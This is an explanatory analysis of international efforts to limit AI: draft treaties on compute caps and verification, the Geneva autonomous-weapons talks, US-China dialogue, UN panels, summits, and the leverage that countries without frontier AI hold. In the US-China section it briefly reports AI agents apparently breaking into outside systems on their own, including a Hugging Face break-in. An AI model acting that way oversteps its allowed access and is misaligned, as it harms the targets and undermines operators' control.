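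Bomb-grade uranium is rare and has few peaceful uses, whereas AI chips are in ordinary commercial use. The same chips can run a hospital's AI system or train a model that a treaty forbids, so inspectors have to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a warhead.

The NPT has remained useful with four nuclear states outside it. But if a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, any country with enough chips might make a treaty against superintelligence pointless by staying out. This would give the country a great deal of weight in negotiations, but also make it a target.

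AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how fast it develops. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, the treaty followed ten years later, and the IAEA adopted stronger inspection rules in 1997. On that timetable, an AI treaty proposed in 2026 would be ready in about 2036 and would get stronger inspection rules in about 2065.

### Two designs for limiting AI

The most detailed draft agreement so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop the training of more powerful general-purpose models until it is safe to continue, which might take decades. In a shorter paper, *International Agreements to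 Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, and asks how such limits should end.

| | Draft of November 2025 | Proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | All members, or a subset they agree on |
| Who is inspected | Any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Left open |
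| Who may leave | Any member, on 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters | Any member, on 4 months' notice |
| What others get | Chips, and supervised use of AI | Nothing specific |

Both designs let a member leave only if "extraordinary events", a phrase from older arms control treaties, threaten its interests. In practice, the member decides for itself whether they do.

#### The draft of November 2025

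The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a smuggler would need many more than 16 chips to break the ban quickly.

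Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would have to report the training. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

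An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. If the two agreed, they could appoint the director, set the budget and amend the treaty for everyone, even though a state normally isn't bound by a treaty amendment it rejects. Other members could propose changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their proposals. It could also admit new council members, which Scher and colleagues expect to include states with particular leverage over AI development.

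Under the draft AI treaty, the two founders would face more routine inspection than anyone else because they have most of the chips. But a surprise inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's unanimous approval, so either founder could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The AI draft partly compensates for this weakness with permanent monitoring of declared data centres, and both governments would be expected to keep spying on each other.

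Other countries would join for access to hardware. Members could buy AI chips and keep using existing models under supervision, while non-members would normally be refused the chips. This is the go-it-alone power Gruber described, because a country that can buy chips freely today would have to join just to keep buying them. The draft offers no share of AI profits, and it allows members to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres of a state that is developing superintelligence.

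Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule has no close precedent. A departing state would have to ship its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or destroy them. Belgium might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States giving up most of the world's AI computing power to leave. The rule would therefore bind the weaker members much more firmly than the two that run the council.

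The design depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would probably be a disaster. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet. If it did, a two-member council could act far faster than a conference of 190 states.

#### The proposal of July 2026

Finke surveyed a series of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what would have to happen for the treaty to end because it had succeeded. They mostly explain how a state can leave early. He notes that some people see the lack of agreed conditions for lifting AI limits as a barrier to an agreement.

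He proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that acts against people's wishes, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

The treaty's short term makes it easier to sign, for the reason Fearon gives, but postpones much of the bargaining until the fifth year. A state that wants to resume the race could then refuse every set of conditions and every extension. With the 32 NATO members and China as parties, even the smallest member could do this, which is presumably why Finke suggests that a subset of members might decide.

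His notice period is short because he worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have about that long to respond. If no outside country could catch up this way, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

The proposal relies mainly on reputation to make states comply. It assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, and it has no inspection scheme of its own. A limit on computing power would also let research into better methods continue. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, five years of that research would have the same effect as a 243-fold increase in computing power.

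### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are the longest-running negotiations between governments on limiting AI. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus.

Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 21 November governments agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia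 and the United States for weakening the text.

Many states think their armies need these weapons, or will soon. Russia is using drones on a huge scale in Ukraine, and a government at war has reason to refuse limits that its enemy might evade. Supporters of consensus also argue that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain only the states least likely to use them.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have the numbers for a majority vote. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the existing talks, as Canada did over landmines. It would bind its members and might make the weapons less respectable. But an army can give up landmines without falling far behind its rivals, and that may not be true of drones that still work when the enemy jams their radio signals.

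### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. China's foreign ministry described the results similarly, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was not clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report.

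The channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But OpenAI needed days to discover that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in, so Washington might not have an explanation in time. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

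US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next US-China meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would learn something about the other's safety work without having to delay a model that failed a test.

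Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026).

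Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement leaves a lot open. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves every strike or switches on a thousand drones and leaves them unsupervised. Nobody has defined a major action, and there are no inspections. An earlier agreement, from November 2024, was narrower and clearer. Xi and President Biden said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

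Scher and colleagues imagine six stages leading to a full agreement and safe superintelligence. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders, and the second includes secure communication channels and notice of large training runs. Diplomacy in 2026 has produced parts of these two stages but nothing from the later ones, which would bring limits and verification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. A government that would do well without an agreement can be less afraid to negotiate but also have less reason to make concessions.

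The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new interim rules to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), says that after the meeting Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump did not want regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

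The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks. AI is on the agenda mainly as a field for innovation, alongside deregulation and energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A G20 declaration would not be legally binding.

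### What the UN bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can't inspect companies or demand their data, and its mandate doesn't allow it to tell governments what to do.

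A UN panel on AI could matter in later negotiations. States can't agree on a limit while they disagree about the danger, and a small country without its own AI experts might trust a UN panel more than an American company. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has filled this role for climate science since 1988. Governments have accepted most of its findings but have still argued for decades over who should cut emissions.

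The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. It does not cover military AI. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and no state has to act on the summary. That makes it easy for every government to attend, including those that have no seat at other AI meetings.

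### The summits and the European convention

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the emphasis to investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was voluntary and contained little about catastrophic risk. More than 80 countries endorsed it, again including the United States and China. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

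The series has no secretariat, budget or permanent rules, so each host can choose the subject and controls the draft for a year. The next host can drop whatever the last one cared about.

Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding international treaty on AI in general. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. It requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people harmed by an AI system should be able to complain and get a remedy. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It did not have enough ratifications by the end of 2025.

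The Council of Europe's AI convention sets no limits on training powerful models, and it exempts national security. The United States, which isn't a member of the Council, took part in the negotiations and pressed for looser rules on private companies. As a compromise, each government can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to companies directly or deal with them in some other way. The negotiators weakened the text partly to get an American signature, but the United States then elected a president who opposes such rules. Countries that join will report to each other on what they have done, but the convention has no court or penalties of its own.

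### Washington against central control, Beijing for the UN

In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

The administration argues that international rules would slow a technology that is almost entirely good and in which the United States leads. This argument has some merit, since the Geneva talks have gone on for more than a decade without producing a rule, and bad rules could easily persist in a body where every state has a veto. Many American officials also fear that authoritarian governments would use a UN regulator to justify censorship, or to hold back American companies while hiding their own projects.

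Critics reply that the United States wants freedom for itself more than it wants decentralisation. Its export order of June 2026 exercised highly centralised control, cutting off users in every country without consulting any of them. Refusing to write common rules also leaves other countries exposed to harm from American models, as Australia found. Trump's talk of joint guardrails with Xi suggests that he may object less to international limits than to letting 190 other states vote on them.

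China says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI, because every country has an equal voice there. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported it, just over three months after China had supported an American resolution on safe AI. Many developing countries have no seat in the G7 or Pax Silica, so China's position has appeal for them.

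Negotiating AI rules through the UN also suits China's interests. China has far fewer chips than the United States but broad support in the General Assembly, so it gains when influence depends more on votes and less on computing power. The assembly's resolutions aren't binding, so China can support them without risk to its own developers. The UN's emphasis on sovereignty also helps China resist criticism of how it uses AI for censorship and surveillance.

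China's conduct elsewhere gives some reason to doubt that it would accept strict limits. It founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN. In the Geneva talks, it has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It also defines these weapons so narrowly that few real ones would meet the definition. Neither government has offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

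## What countries without frontier AI can bargain with

If the United States and China won't accept strict limits on their own, other countries need something to offer them or withhold from them. An asset gives its holder more bargaining power if the United States or China would take a long time to replace it, and less if using it would badly hurt the holder. The replacement times below are rough judgements.

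| Asset | Main holders | Time to replace it | What withholding it costs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | About a decade | Exports, and probably retaliation |
| Chip and memory factories | Taiwan, South Korea | Several years | Its largest export industry, perhaps American protection |
| Minerals | DR Congo, Indonesia, Kazakhstan | Years for a new mine, less with stockpiles | Mining income |
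| Electricity and sites | Gulf states, Norway, Canada, Kazakhstan | Months to a few years | Investment |
| Large markets | EU, India, Brazil | No close substitute for the EU | Use of the best models |
| Capital | Norway, Gulf states, Singapore | Weeks, while investors are keen | Investment returns |
| Expert evaluators | Britain, Japan, Singapore | A year or two | Early sight of new models |
| Votes in international bodies | Nearly every state | Nobody can replace them | Little, unless a larger state retaliates |

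Minerals give countries limited leverage over AI. DR Congo produces about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, and the price roughly doubled in 2025 after it stopped exports. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a ban hurts carmakers long before it hurts AI companies such as OpenAI. Indonesia had more success with nickel. In 2020 it banned exports of raw ore, so companies that wanted the metal had to build smelters there. Most of those companies were Chinese, and Indonesia gained factories and jobs but no say over Chinese technology.

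A country that hosts data centres has the most leverage once they are finished, because the owner can't move the power connection. But the chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the host then needs the owner to send new ones. Capital is the easiest asset to replace. If Norway's wealth fund sold all its AI shares, other investors would buy them.

### ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct the light onto the silicon. A machine costs around €200 million, and the newest type nearly twice that.

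ASML took about two decades, until 2019, to get from early research to machines that chipmakers could use for mass production. China is trying to catch up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. It produced the right light but had not made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. Mass production would probably take longer.

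The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The Dutch took this position under American pressure. Control over these exports is the strongest asset held by any country without frontier AI, but so far it has mostly served American policy. The Dutch did not get secure access to American models in return, and the export order of June 2026 cut off their access along with everyone else's.

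The Dutch would find it much harder to use ASML against the United States. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could stop production too. A ban on new sales would also work slowly, because existing machines would keep running and a new one takes months to install. In a takeoff, the ban would probably take effect too late. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would work faster, but Europeans need the same chip factories for their phones and laptops.

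ASML's sales were €28 billion in 2024, or about 2.5 percent of Dutch GDP, and more than a third were to China. China also has other ways to retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its control order in November.

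A modest demand would be more credible than a threat to stop the world's chip production. For example, the Dutch could ask for six months' notice before any future cut-off of American models, in return for continuing to enforce export controls on China. The United States would give up very little by agreeing.

### The call of September 2026

The Netherlands has also joined a group of countries asking for much more. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists three demands:

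1. Companies should have transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

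Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call for frontier AI control at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States and China did not sign, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that Britain, Japan and India were also missing.

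France isn't on the Finnish president's launch list either, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called the country a non-signatory. France may have joined later, since Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

The call isn't binding and leaves the thresholds and testing rules for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. It sets no penalty for a company or country that refuses. The signatories included the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, and the head of the European Commission, which can withdraw a model from the European market. They did not threaten to use either power. A threat might have driven away signatories such as Singapore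 and the United Arab Emirates, which want American investment.

Some campaigners wanted governments to use the powers they already have. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch said a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to keep out of its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements.

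### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held an online meeting that produced a second appeal, the Paris Call. Its first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States was not among the first signatories.

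The companies also promised ways to shut down their models. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

Macron later suggested a penalty himself. In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, he said that 18 leaders had now signed the Paris Call and that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports the proposal. Access to its market is Europe's strongest asset, but France would need the rest of the EU to agree to use it this way, because EU law sets the main conditions for selling AI there.

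At the same summit, in Bridgetown, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres's envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. He said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

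Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Belonging to both blocs

Countries can also hedge by dealing separately with both frontier states instead of bargaining as a group. Kazakhstan has taken this furthest. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join the American-led Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

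Kazakhstan has useful minerals and cheap electricity. The Associated Press reports that the country signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is considering joining WAICO. Indonesia has joined WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said it should be able to join both groups and choose the best system. Saudi Arabia hedges by seeking technology from both China and the United States. Its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom has a deal for Nvidia's chips.

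The US State Department has warned countries against joining rival initiatives. Whether the warning deters a country depends on how much each group is worth to it. Suppose the American group is worth 6 to Kazakhstan and the Chinese group 4. By joining both instead of only the American group, Kazakhstan gains 4 but loses 6 if Washington then expels it. It should therefore join both if the chance of expulsion is below two-thirds (4 divided by 6).

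If, to use invented figures, the American group is worth 12 to Singapore and the Chinese group only 2, Singapore gains from joining both only if the chance of being expelled from the American group is below one-sixth. A warning that Kazakhstan ignores might therefore still deter Singapore. Washington also has a reason not to carry out its threat against Kazakhstan, which could respond by sending more of its minerals to China.

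Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls countries without frontier AI "swing countries". China needs to attract them because it has fewer allies than the United States. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that India can benefit from the competition between the two powers, though India has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO.

Hedging can weaken joint bargaining because a government that can get a good offer for itself has less reason to hold out with others. The benefits of a separate deal, such as a data centre in Kazakhstan, don't extend to other countries, such as Kenya.

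### They want different things

Countries without frontier AI also disagree about what to ask for. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements from September's meetings:

- Türkiye wants binding rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged faster work on a UN convention.
- Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously but fears what a slowdown might do to latecomers. "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," said its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar.
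- Nigeria objects to putting the risks first. Vice President Kashim Shettima said the country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".
- Argentina wants little regulation. President Javier Milei promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives.
- India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.
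- Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

Pakistan's worry is reasonable, because if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development and also stopped selling their best models, their companies would keep their lead and everyone else would have weaker models to work with. A slowdown that kept those models on sale would give other countries time to catch up.

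Argentina's position is a problem for governments that want strict rules. If the convention Türkiye wants were adopted without Argentina, some companies might move their riskier work to Argentina, which would gain investment because other countries had regulated AI.

These were speeches, and governments can change their positions when negotiations start. European governments that want testing could pay for the computing power and training that Bangladesh wants, in return for its support for their standards. The Bridgetown summit covered safety and access together, but it was not meant to produce a negotiated agreement.

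### Can these countries change anything?

Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". These countries may therefore need to align with the United States to get chips and data centres, and may have little influence over AI's future. The June order and the White House's request that developers delay sending new models to Britain's evaluators both support this view.

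The opposing argument is that countries can do more together than alone, because a coalition can put subjects on the agenda that the frontier states would rather avoid. The Paris Call cited the September appeal, and Guterres endorsed its proposal for an institution. The Tribune suggests that India help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions themselves.

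A coalition can also make it expensive for a developer to stay out of its members' markets. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual sales, and a country that accounts for 2 percent of them demands tests that would cost $3 billion. Leaving that country would cost the developer only $1 billion in sales, so it leaves. If countries that account for 30 percent of its sales make the same demand, leaving would cost $15 billion, so it runs the tests.

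This works only if the coalition stays together. The developer could offer one member early access to its next model in exchange for dropping the demand, or Washington could threaten all of them with tariffs. If the coalition held and the developer left their markets anyway, the members' hospitals and companies would have to use another model. That is tolerable while good open-weight models are only months behind, but it could be very harmful in a takeoff.

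### The landmine treaty

Canada used a coalition of this kind to ban antipersonnel landmines. In October 1996, after consensus talks in Geneva stalled, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. Austria prepared a draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. In December, 122 states signed.

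Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991 and became the largest donor to mine clearance. This fits the claim that a coalition can influence states that stay out, though the treaty can't explain all of it, since the United States had already stopped exporting these mines in 1992.

Other evidence favours the sceptics. International disapproval has little effect when a government thinks it needs a weapon to survive. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. Finland, which co-sponsored the September call on AI, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia.

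Countries without frontier AI would also have less to give up than the members of the landmine treaty did. Those members gave up mines they owned, which saved lives even though Russia and the United States did not join. A promise by Norway and Kenya not to train frontier models would change nothing, because neither country trains them. Landmines were cheap and had limited military use, whereas investors value a single AI company at $2 trillion. Leicht and Winter-Levy's pessimism about limits on training therefore seems right.

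A coalition has a better chance of setting conditions on what its members buy. Members could agree that their hospitals, banks and ministries will use only models that independent evaluators have tested. Developers would then have a financial reason to comply, even if neither the United States nor China signed the agreement. However, the rule would not cover models that companies keep for their own use.
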